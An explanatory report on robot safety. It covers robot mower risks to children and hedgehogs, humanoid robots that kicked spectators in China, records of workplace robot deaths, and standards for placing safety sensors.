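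Jungfer writes that seven of the eight mowers in the 2024 test passed the European standard for children's feet. Stiftung Warentest still marked down all eight because it applied stricter criteria and also considered injuries to children's arms. A housing can keep out the standard foot and still let in a smaller hand, so a buyer who reads "meets the safety standard" on the box may not know whether the mower was found to protect children's hands or only their feet.

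### Injuries and recalls

Koskimäki and Sinikumpu (2026), in *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment*, found ten children under 13 who needed surgery for lawn mower injuries to their arms or legs at Oulu University Hospital in Finland between 2009 and 2023. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the ten accidents, and nine happened in home yards. None of the children was operating the mower.

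In the Finnish series, robot mowers could have caused at most two of the injuries. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because the series has only ten cases from one hospital over 15 years, and robot mowers were much rarer at the start of that period. Injury rates for ride-on mowers don't apply to robot mowers either. A robot mower has a much smaller motor and blades, but it cuts a narrower strip, so it runs for hours on a lawn that a person could mow in one, often with nobody watching. With both kinds of mower, the people hurt are children who are near the machine and have no control over it.

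An American recall shows that a robot mower's housing and lift sensor both matter. In April 2008 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2008) announced a recall of about 530 LawnBott robot mowers for repair, because a gap at the side could let a foot past the shield and the blades kept turning when someone lifted the machine. There seem to have been no similar US recalls in 2025 or 2026, but there may have been some in Europe, where robot mowers are more common. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission banned sales of new foreign-made models, but for national security reasons, according to Consumer Reports.

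### Hedgehogs as test bodies

Researchers cannot test robot mowers on children. The closest they have come to a controlled test on real small bodies is using hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres.

In 2020 Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 mowers on 70 hedgehog carcasses, from dependent young under 200 grams to adults of more than a kilogram. They placed each carcass three metres in front of the mower, in line with its centre, so that the mower reached it at full speed with its blades turning. They tested each mower on one carcass from each of four weight classes, in three positions: on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and standing to face it. This made 12 tests per mower and 216 in all.

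No mower detected a hedgehog carcass without touching it, including four models with ultrasonic sensors and one with a camera. Many machines nudged or flipped the carcass, then turned away without damaging it. Others drove over it. None detected the smallest hedgehogs, but in 36 tests these were low enough to pass under the blades with no visible injury. In the other 180 tests, the blades injured the carcass 45 times. The injuries ranged from small punctures to severed legs, disembowelment and one partial decapitation.

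Injury rates differed greatly between mowers. One Honda model injured the carcass in eight of nine scored tests, while another Honda injured it in none of 12. Mowers with fixed blades caused injuries in 27 of 50 tests, and those with pivoting blades in 18 of 130. The camera model, which had fixed blades, caused injuries in three of its 11 scored tests. Mowers with skid plates caused one injury in 38 tests.

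These comparisons are less secure than they look, because the statistical test treated every run as independent, even though repeated runs with one mower test only one design. Safety features also tended to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, allowed for differences between models and found no feature that clearly changed the risk. But only two of the 19 mowers in the new tests had fixed blades, so this is weak evidence against the earlier finding. It remains very plausible that folding blades do less damage.

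The later tests used hedgehogs of 250 to 600 grams in six positions. Most took place in a hall at Husqvarna's headquarters, on the coconut matting that the European mower standard recommends. None of the mowers had a camera. One turned away before contact, but when the researchers repeated the test, it drove over the animal. They suspect the mower had detected their filming equipment in the background the first time.

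An animal's chance of injury depended more on its height than on its weight or girth. The chance rose with height up to about seven centimetres and then fell. This is expected from the position of the shell and blades, since a very low body passes beneath the blades and a tall one stops the mower, while bodies in between are cut.

Rasmussen and colleagues used the results to design a standard test with hedgehog dummies of two sizes and 60 runs for each size. A mower fails if its blades injure a dummy even once, and it counts as safe only if it never drives over one. Tests with a hedgehog dummy or a fake foot need many runs because a dangerous mower can easily pass a few. For example, a mower that injures 5% of the hedgehogs it meets has about a 60% chance of getting through ten runs without an injury, but only about a 5% chance of getting through 60.

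### Newer mowers with cameras

Newer camera mowers have been tested less often and less thoroughly, but the results suggest an improvement. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the Greens in the German parliament, cites a 2025 test in which five models did not reliably avoid hedgehogs, but adds that more recent models have made considerable progress, especially those that combine cameras with laser sensors. The motion calls for a ban on mowing at night, so the Greens had little reason to exaggerate this progress. The retailer Galaxus, which sells robot mowers, found in a 2025 review that a Mammotion mower with a camera consistently recognised a dummy hedgehog and drove around it.

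Husqvarna introduced cameras with object recognition in 2026. Its *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* claims that the mower identifies an object and responds according to its type, even at night. Consumer Reports warns that mowers that navigate by camera may work less well in the dark. It gave all the models it recommends top marks for safety, but still advises keeping children off the lawn while a mower is running.

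A mower that uses a camera to classify objects can avoid a hand before touching it, while a bumper detects the hand only on contact. But the mower can also misclassify an object, for example by labelling fingers in long grass as a leaf and driving on. The risk of injury then depends on whether the mower stops when it is unsure what an object is, and whether it still has contact sensors and pivoting blades as a backup.

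heise online's *Crash test* describes a project by the computer magazine c't, the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research and a crash-test company to build standard hedgehog dummies that makers and testers could both use, so that their results would be comparable.

### From hedgehogs to hands

The results for contact sensors apply fairly well to people, because a bumper or lift sensor responds to height, weight and resistance, whether it meets an animal or a person. A hedgehog seven centimetres high is close in height to a small child's foot. The 2018 dummy tests are consistent with this, since the standing child dummy stopped every mower and the crawling one did not.

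The injury rates from the hedgehog tests do not apply to children. A half-kilogram hedgehog carcass slides or flips when a mower pushes it, while a child's foot is attached to a leg and body and may trigger the bumper sooner. However, a child's hand is thinner than any hedgehog in the later tests, and a child can reach under the mower from the side. Unlike a carcass, a child may also pull back in time or grab at the machine.

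There is even less evidence on camera-based detection. Whether a classifier recognises a hedgehog depends on the images in its training data, and good performance on hedgehogs is almost no evidence that it will recognise a toddler's hand half hidden in the grass. To test that, someone would have to run the mower many times at a model hand placed the same way, in daylight and at dusk.

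## Robots that struck bystanders in public places, 2016 to 2026

On 7 July 2016 a security robot on patrol at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy, Harwin Cheng. His mother and the robot's maker, Knightscope, agree that he touched the robot and fell, but disagree about how it happened and whether the robot then drove over his foot.

### The patrol robot in Palo Alto

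The K5 robot stood five feet (1.5 metres) tall and weighed 300 pounds (136 kilograms), according to Crowe (2016) in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*. Farber (2016), in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, quotes the family as saying that it hit the boy's head and he fell down. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* adds that his mother, Tiffany Teng, saw him bump into the robot and then saw it run over his right foot. She tried to push it back.

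Knightscope (2016) gave a different sequence of events in its incident report. The boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell. The company listed a scrape on his leg and a bruise with minor swelling, apologised, and called the collision a "freakish accident". The robot resumed its patrol once his guardians had picked him up and the path was clear.

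The K5 had nearly 30 sensors, including laser rangefinders and sonar, and Knightscope claimed they covered distances from less than an inch to over 300 feet. A collision should also have triggered a vibration alert and the drive motor fault that occurs when the robot meets an obstacle. Neither appeared, and a company spokesperson told KTVU that this was evidence that the robot had not run over anyone.

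The absence of both signals is weak evidence that the robot did not run over the boy's foot. By Knightscope's own account, the boy hit the robot and fell without setting off either signal, so a small foot under a wheel might not have set them off either. The company's accounts also differ on when the robot stopped. Knightscope wrote in its report that the robot stopped at the moment of contact, but KTVU, summarizing what the company saw on the robot's video, reported that it stopped before the boy ran into it. Teng replied that the robot's cameras may have missed part of what happened. Knightscope described its sensor data but did not include them in the report.

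Neither side suggested that the software had labelled the boy as something else. If Knightscope is right, the robot detected him and steered away, as it would from a shopping trolley. If Teng is right about the foot, one possible cause is a blind zone near the wheels. Another is that the robot was acting on outdated information about the boy, because a toddler can reverse direction faster than a robot updates its plan. At its usual speed of about 1 mph, the K5 covered some 45 centimetres a second.

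The shopping centre suspended its robot patrols pending an investigation, according to The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall*. Knightscope said the incident was its first reported injury, but Teng said a guard had told her that a robot hit another child the same week. Both accounts could be true if nobody had reported the earlier collision.

### Three accidents in China

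The K5 was supposed to avoid people while it drove around. The three humanoid robots that hurt spectators in China a decade later were performing or rehearsing shows, and two of them injured someone with a martial-arts kick.

| Date and place | Machine | What happened | Injury | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025, science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei | Unitree humanoid | It took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, hitting a five-year-old girl in the face | Four baby teeth lost, three stitches in the face | None |
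| February 2026, shopping plaza in Chengdu, Sichuan | Humanoid about 1.6 metres tall, make not reported | It left its preset path and knocked down an elderly spectator in the front row | Soft-tissue bruising | None |
| June 2026, amusement area of the botanical garden in Urumqi, Xinjiang | Unitree G1 | It kicked a boy in the stomach during a spinning kick | Pain, but reportedly no serious injury | None |

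The magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly) reported the Chengdu case and the missing barriers in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). Da Costa writes in *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* that the Urumqi show was for Children's Day, which China celebrates on 1 June.

The Xiangyang accident is the best documented, although it was not widely reported until August 2026, nine months later. The girl was visiting the museum with her kindergarten. Her mother, Ms Wang, watched the museum's security video several times and described it to reporters for 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). At about 10:15 am, the children were standing around the robot when a member of staff steered it towards them. The girl stood still, and its foot hit the left side of her upper lip. The kick knocked out one front tooth and loosened another, which also fell out. She lost two more during treatment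 because the kick had damaged her gums.

A museum official, Ms Xiao, said the robot was in a training rehearsal rather than a scheduled public show. Ms Wang said the kindergarten had gone to watch the robot perform. Both statements could be true, but a rehearsal is a worse time than a show to let children stand around a robot, because the operator is still learning what it will do.

### How a robot performs a kick

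Engineers usually create a robot's performance routine by recording a dancer's or martial artist's movements and adapting them to the robot's proportions and joint ranges. They can also design the movements on a computer. Either method produces a list of target angles for every joint at every instant.

Simply playing back the list would soon topple the robot, because floors are uneven and motors are inexact. A controller therefore corrects the movement many times a second. In many recent robots it is a neural network that engineers have trained in simulation. It reads the joint angles and a motion sensor that measures the body's tilt and rotation, compares them with the recording, and adjusts the targets to keep the robot upright. At each joint, a simple rule often turns the target into a push from the motor:

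torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

The further a joint lags behind its target, the harder the motor pushes. If, to use invented numbers, the stiffness is 100 newton-metres per radian and a child's body holds the leg 0.3 radians (17 degrees) behind the recording, the formula's first term comes to 30 newton-metres, pushing the leg toward the child. The motor responds to the child's body as it would to friction in the joint. Most of the harm probably comes from the speed of the foot at first contact, before any correction matters.

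A robot can make these movements without a camera. According to TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, an operator in shows like the one in Urumqi usually steers the robot by remote control and starts stored moves. A robot can also copy a person's movements in real time. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a G1 that kicked an engineer while copying human movements. A robot in this mode can copy a kick accurately even when someone is standing in front of it.

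It is less certain whether the robots in Xiangyang and Urumqi had obstacle sensing running when they kicked. TechRadar reports that this type of robot avoids objects as it walks. A shop notice from the Beijing Municipal Government, *Here Comes World's First Unitree Store* (2026), lists autonomous obstacle avoidance for Unitree's robot dog but only dancing, martial arts and boxing for the G1. The notice is promotional, so the omission is only a weak hint. There is also a practical reason to leave avoidance out of a stored kick. The robot is balancing on one foot, and a sudden change in the other leg's motion could make it fall.

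In both cases, therefore, the robot most likely kicked without obstacle sensing, though confirming this would require Unitree's control software or the robots' logs. If so, the robots did not misperceive the children. If sensing was active, it either missed the children or did not stop the leg in time. Ms Wang's family repeatedly asked for the operating log, the operator's training records and an investigation report, but as of late August nobody had provided them.

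The Chengdu incident may have been a different kind of failure, since the robot went somewhere it was not supposed to go. The published account doesn't give a cause. A robot on a preset path has to estimate its own position, and that estimate can drift if its feet slip. An operator's mistake or a software fault could also have sent the robot to the wrong place.

### Misjudged distance, or working as intended

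Ms Xiao said the Xiangyang incident happened because the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. He worked for Anda Chuangzhan, which ran the museum's services. Local authorities later gave the same explanation, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026) in the newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News). It is probably true, but it also means that the children's safety depended mainly on the operator's eyesight. He had to judge how far a spinning foot would reach after two steps, and a kick is too quick for anyone to correct a bad guess.

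The subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) attributes the phrase "as intended" to engineers in describing the Urumqi incident. The article neither names nor quotes any engineers, so the phrase cannot be treated as testimony. It may still be right in a narrow sense, since the robot seems to have performed the kick properly, but with a boy within its reach.

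Accounts differ on how the boy came within the robot's reach. Lim (2026) writes in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that he leaned in close. TechRadar describes the robot dancing down an aisle of children before it kicked him. His parents said that staff were operating the robot and did not help afterwards, according to the Russian state broadcaster's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). If children lined both sides of the robot's route, a small lean would have put him within its reach, and the organisers should have expected a child to lean in.

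Reports of the kick's strength are unreliable. Lim gives a force of about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object, but 100 newtons is only what such an object weighs at rest. The number may be a garbled version of the joint torque, which Futurism puts at over 100 newton-metres for a robot of roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms). Nobody seems to have measured the force of the impact, which depends mainly on the foot's speed, the mass behind it and the softness of the target.

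### The pushed robot in Saratov

In a video that spread in early September 2026, a humanoid robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, appears to retaliate against a customer. Guevara (2026), in *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed*, describes a man who offers the robot his hand, gets no response and pushes it. The robot then takes up a fighting stance and kicks towards him. The man dodged and the kick missed, according to the newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News), in *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡* (2026), though many headlines called it an attack.

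SoloDuque (2026) suggests in *¿Se «emberracaron» las máquinas?* that the robot may have been making an abrupt automatic movement to recover its balance. Humanoids make such movements, which can be violent. Landymore reports in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* that in another Chinese show, a G1 lost its balance, thrashed its limbs on the ground and bloodied the nose of a man who had tried to steady it.

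The timing doesn't fit an attempt to regain balance, though. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) reports that the robot made the martial-arts moves a few seconds after the push. A falling robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum. Its lean grows about 2.7-fold every √(*h*/*g*), where *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If *h* is 0.7 metres, that interval is 0.27 seconds, so a robot one degree past its balance point hits the floor in a little over a second unless it takes a step. A robot still standing several seconds later has already recovered. Standing on one leg to kick would also make its balance worse.

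新京报 mentions a small hop before the kick, which could have been a recovery step. The kick itself looks much more like a stored routine. Someone may have started it by remote control, or the shop may have programmed the robot to respond to a push. It may also have been a stunt, because the shop published the video itself and iXBT.com (2026) notes that a woman behind the counter hardly reacted. The shop had made no public comment by then.

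None of these reports describes the robot identifying the man as anything. But OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store*, another AI-generated entry, lists "recognition/object detection" among the system's tasks. The monitor's Xiangyang entry, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, similarly attributes the injury to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum said a person was operating the robot. These labels go beyond the evidence, as the AI Incident Database's did for Goseong.

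### Keeping the crowd out of reach

A fence would have protected the children in Xiangyang and Urumqi whether or not the robots could sense them. The fence should be at least 2.7 metres from the robot's starting point if a routine carries the robot forward one metre, its leg reaches 0.7 metres and a child might lean or step in by another metre. That distance doesn't allow for stumbles, such as the failed side flip in October 2026 after which Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

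A robot that can walk off its path needs a barrier that holds back the robot as well as the crowd. A line on the floor would not have stopped the robot in Chengdu. An emergency stop has an added risk with walking robots, because cutting the power can make them fall on someone. This is one reason they need their own standards.

The manager of a Chinese amusement park, whom 中国新闻周刊 calls by the pseudonym Huang Nan, described stricter precautions than those in the three accidents. The park has four designated operators, and each show has a safety attendant as well as an operator. The park bans large, fast movements while the robots interact with children, and clears the crowd before big moves. But Huang said these precautions depend on self-discipline, since the industry has no common standard and operators don't know what would count as compliance. Anyone who can afford a robot can go into business,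 and the remote control is easy for a beginner to learn. The magazine also cites a forecast that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026.

Experts quoted by the magazine want safety assessments before robots enter shopping centres, tourist sites and schools. They also want common training standards for operators and mandatory incident reports. Huang asked how far robots should be kept from children and whether operators should need a licence. Distance rules are the most urgent of these measures because they work even when the operator makes a mistake.

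Incident reports would have helped too. The Xiangyang museum opened its humanoid exhibit to the public a month after the kick, and the family settled only after the case became news in August 2026. By then the robot in Urumqi had kicked a boy in much the same way, with children close by and no barrier.

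## How often misperception figures in recorded robot injuries

Famous accidents are often unusual, so the cases described so far may be a poor guide to how robots normally hurt people. Official injury records cover many more accidents, but in much less detail. Most of these accidents involve a fixed machine in a factory and a worker who had come within its reach, often to repair it or clear a fault. The records rarely include what the machine had sensed.

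### The main sets of records

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the best count of deaths. Layne, who works for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research body, searched the official census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to check that a robot was involved. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers severe injuries, using the reports that employers must send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) after events such as an amputation or a hospital admission.

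*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) draws on South Korea's official accident statistics and investigation reports. The newest and largest series is *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (March 2026), in which Suresh, Konda and colleagues examined 2,399 claims by injured workers and judged that 1,076 involved a robot.

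| Source | What it covers | Count | Main shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths at work, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 83% stationary robots, 17% mobile; maintenance in at least 59%; 61% caught in running machinery |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | Severe US work injuries, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | 70% of accidents with stationary robots, 30% with mobile ones |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korean work accidents, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 46% during operation, 43% during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation; 52% caught or crushed, 36% collisions |
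| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 87% fixed robots, 6% mobile; 58% contact with objects or equipment, 21% overexertion, 11% falls, slips and trips |

Layne, Lee and Suresh sorted their cases by factors such as machine, task and type of contact. None of them included a category for robots that mistook a person for something else, so any estimate of the share of such cases must be indirect.

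### Repairs, jams and sensors

Fatal robot accidents in the United States happen most often during maintenance, which accounted for 24 of the 41 deaths Layne studied. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths included the specific task, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

The true share of deaths that happened during maintenance is probably higher than 24 in 41. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 16 of the 22 deaths from 2005 to 2017, compared with 8 of the 19 in earlier years. But the later descriptions are also fuller, with the type of robot given in 20 of the 22 cases, compared with only 10 of the 19 earlier ones. Some of the older accidents probably happened during maintenance that nobody wrote down, so the later figure of 73% is the better guide.

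It is harder to tell how many of these people were inside a robot's cell, the enclosed area around it, because only ten of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain. But someone unjamming a robot usually has to be within its reach, and in 32 of the deaths the robot hit or caught the victim while moving under its own power.

The Korean figures are more evenly split between maintenance and operation, but part of the difference comes from how the work is classified. According to Lee and colleagues, the accidents during operation happened in abnormal work, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Many American employers would call such work maintenance. Older studies from Sweden and Japan, which OSHA cites in its manual for inspectors, also found that many robot accidents happened during programming, testing, setup or repair.

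Among the severe American injuries, stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile ones mainly broke legs and feet. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* lists pinching and pinning among the most frequently reported mechanisms for stationary robots. A robot can cause all of these injuries without perceiving anything, and in 2016 Murashov et al. observed that most industrial robots were unaware of their surroundings.

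Many of the Ohio claims can't involve any misperception. The robot had no power in 202 of them (19%). Strains and falls account for 336 claims (31%), some of which may be among those 202, and include back injuries from lifting robot parts. Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as "collaborative", a label that covers shared tasks such as welding and material handling. The figure doesn't show that robots built to work beside people cause most injuries, and few factories had such robots in 2001, when the series starts.

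### Robert Williams, 1979

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, is usually described as the first person killed by a robot. He died in a storage area where robotic arms fetched parts from shelves. Judge J.B. Sullivan wrote in a Michigan appeal ruling that Williams had entered the third level to investigate a malfunction. The ruling dates his death to 26 January 1979, but most other accounts give 25 January.

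Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times, reports that a colleague asked Williams to climb up because the system seemed to be giving the wrong number of parts, while the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says that he was fetching a part himself because the robot was too slow. An arm hit him in the head and kept working. Layne writes that nobody found him for another 30 minutes. A jury ordered the manufacturer, Unit Handling Systems, to pay his family $10 million. The family had claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

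The robot most likely had no way to sense Williams. The family's claim comes from a lawsuit, but the robot kept working for half an hour after the accident, which supports it. If the Times account is right, the system had false information about castings, which brought Williams to the shelf but played no part in the robot striking him.

### The third cycle, March 2018

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary of a fatal accident on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old American worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The worker watched the cell's three robots complete two cycles and entered the area of one robot during the third cycle. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place, where a probe pierced the skull.

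A person deliberately started the robot, which then seems to have made the same movement as in the previous two cycles. A sensor error is therefore not needed to explain the death, even though a faulty sensor was the reason for the visit. It is harder to tell whether sensing was absent or had a blind zone, because OSHA's summary does not give the worker's position during the first two cycles. If the worker was outside the fence, a working gate interlock or light curtain should have stopped the robots when the worker went back in, but a worker who was inside had already passed any such device.

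### Between robot and jig, Shizuoka

The Japanese record is even shorter. In June 2025 an agency worker was operating equipment on a welding line at a factory in Shizuoka prefecture that made vehicle parts or similar transport equipment. To check the equipment, the worker leaned in between a welding jig and a transfer robot, which carries parts from one station to the next. The robot trapped the worker against the jig. The worker died in hospital on 7 January 2026, according to *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, a list of deaths from the prefecture's labour bureau (静岡労働局).

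The bureau's entry gives the hour of the accident, the size of the company and the type of machine, an industrial robot. It doesn't mention a fence, sensor or stopping device. The robot may have had no way to sense people, or the worker may have been in its blind zone. The bureau does not suggest that the robot mistook the worker for a part.

### Records too thin to classify

The classification of several other deaths depends on one more detail. In June 2016 Regina Elsea, 20, entered a robotic station at a car-parts plant in Alabama to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) reports that the employer had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance. Her death involved a false trigger if clearing the fault gave the robot the signal it was waiting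 for, but not if a colleague pressed a button.

SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a death in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot when an 18-year-old went in to clean another sensor. A colleague then reset the machine from the control panel without knowing that he was inside. The entrance sensors had detected him correctly, but no sensor covered the place where he was working.

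The next table applies the five failures to ten deaths. The 1984 case comes from Layne and *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a report by the US Centers for Disease Control, and the 1994 case comes from OSHA's *Accident Report Detail*. The technician's death, which is undated here, comes from ISHN.

| Death | Best fit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, storage system, 1979 | Absent sensing | Independent evidence about safety devices |
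| Worker who entered a die-casting cell with the power on, 1984 | Absent sensing | Whether the cell had any presence sensor |
| Worker adjusting a wheel-handling machine, 1994 | Unclear; he apparently started the robot with the controls in his hands | Which safeguards were active |
| Machine operator hit by a robotic platform, Nebraska, 1999 | False trigger, from an accidentally tripped light sensor | What tripped the sensor |
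| Mould setter on top of a robot, looking for tools, Michigan, about 2001 | Absent sensing or blind zone | Any description of the sensors |
| Technician at a car-parts plant | Unclear | How the robot came to enter her work area |
| Elsea, Alabama, 2016 | Unclear; possibly a false trigger | What restarted the robot |
| Worker checking a sensor repair, 2018 | Absent sensing or blind zone | Where the worker stood |
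| Worker cleaning a sensor, 2024 | Blind zone | Little |
| Agency worker, Shizuoka, 2025 | Absent sensing or blind zone | Any description of the safeguards |

Six of the ten deaths cannot be assigned to a single failure, even though each was described individually. Ordinary injury claims are harder to classify. The Ohio descriptions are one to three sentences long, and Suresh and colleagues could not tell from 55% of them whether the robot was in a cage, or from 33% whether it had power.

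No description in the table points to a wrong class failure, but that alone is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Even if they caused 26% of all robot deaths, ten deaths picked at random would include none about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), and the deaths in the table weren't picked at random. The stronger argument is that a robot without a classifier can't put a person in the wrong class.

### What the counts miss

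Nobody knows how many robot injuries there are, partly because official systems have had no separate code for robots. Schoonover and colleagues note this problem and add that injury databases lack detailed information about how the accidents happened. Without a code, researchers search for keywords, so their totals depend on which keywords they use and what they count as a robot. NIOSH identified at least 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, according to EHS Today. Layne's later study found 41 over a longer period.

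A search can also return cases that have little to do with robots. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" lists 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024. One is a death from natural causes, and in another an electrical flash burned an employee whose wrench had touched a live part. Missed cases affect the totals more. In 1985, six years after Williams died at Ford, even a NIOSH report called the die-casting death the first documented American robot fatality.

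None of the four studies uses records from the robots' own sensors. An investigator who interviews colleagues and looks at a stopped machine can easily learn that someone went through a gate, but not what signal the controller received a second before the arm moved. This favours explanations that blame the victim. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents (64%) to unsafe behaviour, and 148 of these to people entering dangerous places. But each time, a robot was able to hurt someone within its reach, so an engineer could reasonably attribute many of the same accidents to missing sensors or blind zones.

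Injury rates aren't available either, because nobody records how many hours people spend near robots. Maintenance accounts for 43% of the Korean accidents. If it took up 5% of those hours, an invented figure, an hour of maintenance would be about 14 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. A different percentage could make the ratio much lower or higher. The lack of exposure data also makes trends hard to interpret. Ohio's yearly claims fell by about half between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate a rate because they lacked reliable employee counts.

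All four studies cover injuries at work, so they would not include the boy in Moscow, the children whom humanoid robots kicked in China or the woman whose hair went into a vacuum cleaner. They may therefore miss some cases of misperception, since cars, newer lawn mowers and other machines used around the public are more likely than an old welding robot to have software that recognises objects.

News coverage errs in the opposite direction, so a reader who knows robot accidents only from the news will overestimate how often misperception was the cause. The claim that a robot in Goseong mistook a man for a box of vegetables was reported worldwide, while the Shizuoka death received a few lines in a regional list. News outlets also retell strange or historic deaths long afterward. In 2026, IBTimes UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him* retold the Williams case, 47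 years after it happened.

### The share that misperception could explain

The published figures support only rough limits on how many of the 41 American deaths involved a robot mistaking a person for something else. Stationary robots account for 34 of the deaths, and Layne writes that most cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. If none of the stationary robots had software that could make this mistake, only the seven deaths with mobile machines remain. One of the seven is presumably the forklift death in Washington State, where the sensors reacted to any obstruction in their field. Excluding it leaves six deaths, or 15%, as a generous upper limit. The true number is probably zero or one, because most mobile factory machines of that period also detected obstacles without identifying them. The limit could be too low, since a few stationary robots may have used cameras to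 recognise parts.

False triggers are probably more common. The 1999 death in Nebraska is a clear example. Twelve of the 41 people died while clearing jams, cleaning sensors or looking for faults, and that work can easily give a waiting robot the signal to move. Some of those deaths may have been false triggers, but a colleague's restart or an ordinary cycle would explain others equally well. False triggers could account for anywhere from a few per cent to perhaps a third of the deaths, and only the controllers' records could narrow that range.

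Both estimates apply to older machines. Layne's data stop in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe-injury reports in 2022, so they contain little or nothing about the camera-guided robots that factories and warehouses have installed since. Wrong class failures may become more common as more robots rely on software to recognise their surroundings. The Tempe crash shows that such a failure can contribute to a death, but investigators could establish this only because the car had recorded every label it assigned.

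## Standards and laws on detecting people near robots

Most of the machines in the injury records could not tell a person from a box, and factory safety rules have never required them to. The rules rely on simpler protections: a fence that keeps people out, a sensor that stops the machine when anything enters, or movement gentle enough that contact does not injure anyone.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a new law on machinery, requires protective devices to prevent moving parts from starting while an operator can reach them, and to prevent people from reaching the parts while they are moving. If a component of the device is missing or fails, the machine must stop or stay still.

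### How far away a sensor has to be

A sensor can detect a person instantly and still fail to protect them if the arm needs too long to stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard ISO 13855, therefore sets a minimum distance between the place where the sensor reacts and the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

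*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*S* is the distance. *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. *T* is the time from the sensor's reaction until the machine is safe. *D*<sub>DS</sub> is how far a part of the body can get past the sensor before it reacts, and *Z* is a margin for things like measurement error and weakening brakes.

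Suppose someone walks towards a robot that needs 0.5 seconds to stop. The beams in front of it are far enough apart for an arm to reach 0.85 metres through them before the body blocks one. If *Z* is zero, the distance is 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 metres. Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 centimetres, so a sensor placed far enough from a new robot may be too close once the robot's brakes have worn.

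The 2010 edition used a single allowance, *C*, in place of *D*<sub>DS</sub> and *Z*, which gives the same answer in this example. The new edition mainly changes how installers find the allowance. In *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls Drives Automation, 2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor manufacturer Leuze explains that installers must now consider whether people can reach over, through or under the sensor's field. The lowest beam of a light grid could previously be 30 centimetres above the floor, which left room for an arm. The limit is now 20 centimetres, and neighbouring beams may be no more than 40 centimetres apart, so that people cannot climb between them.

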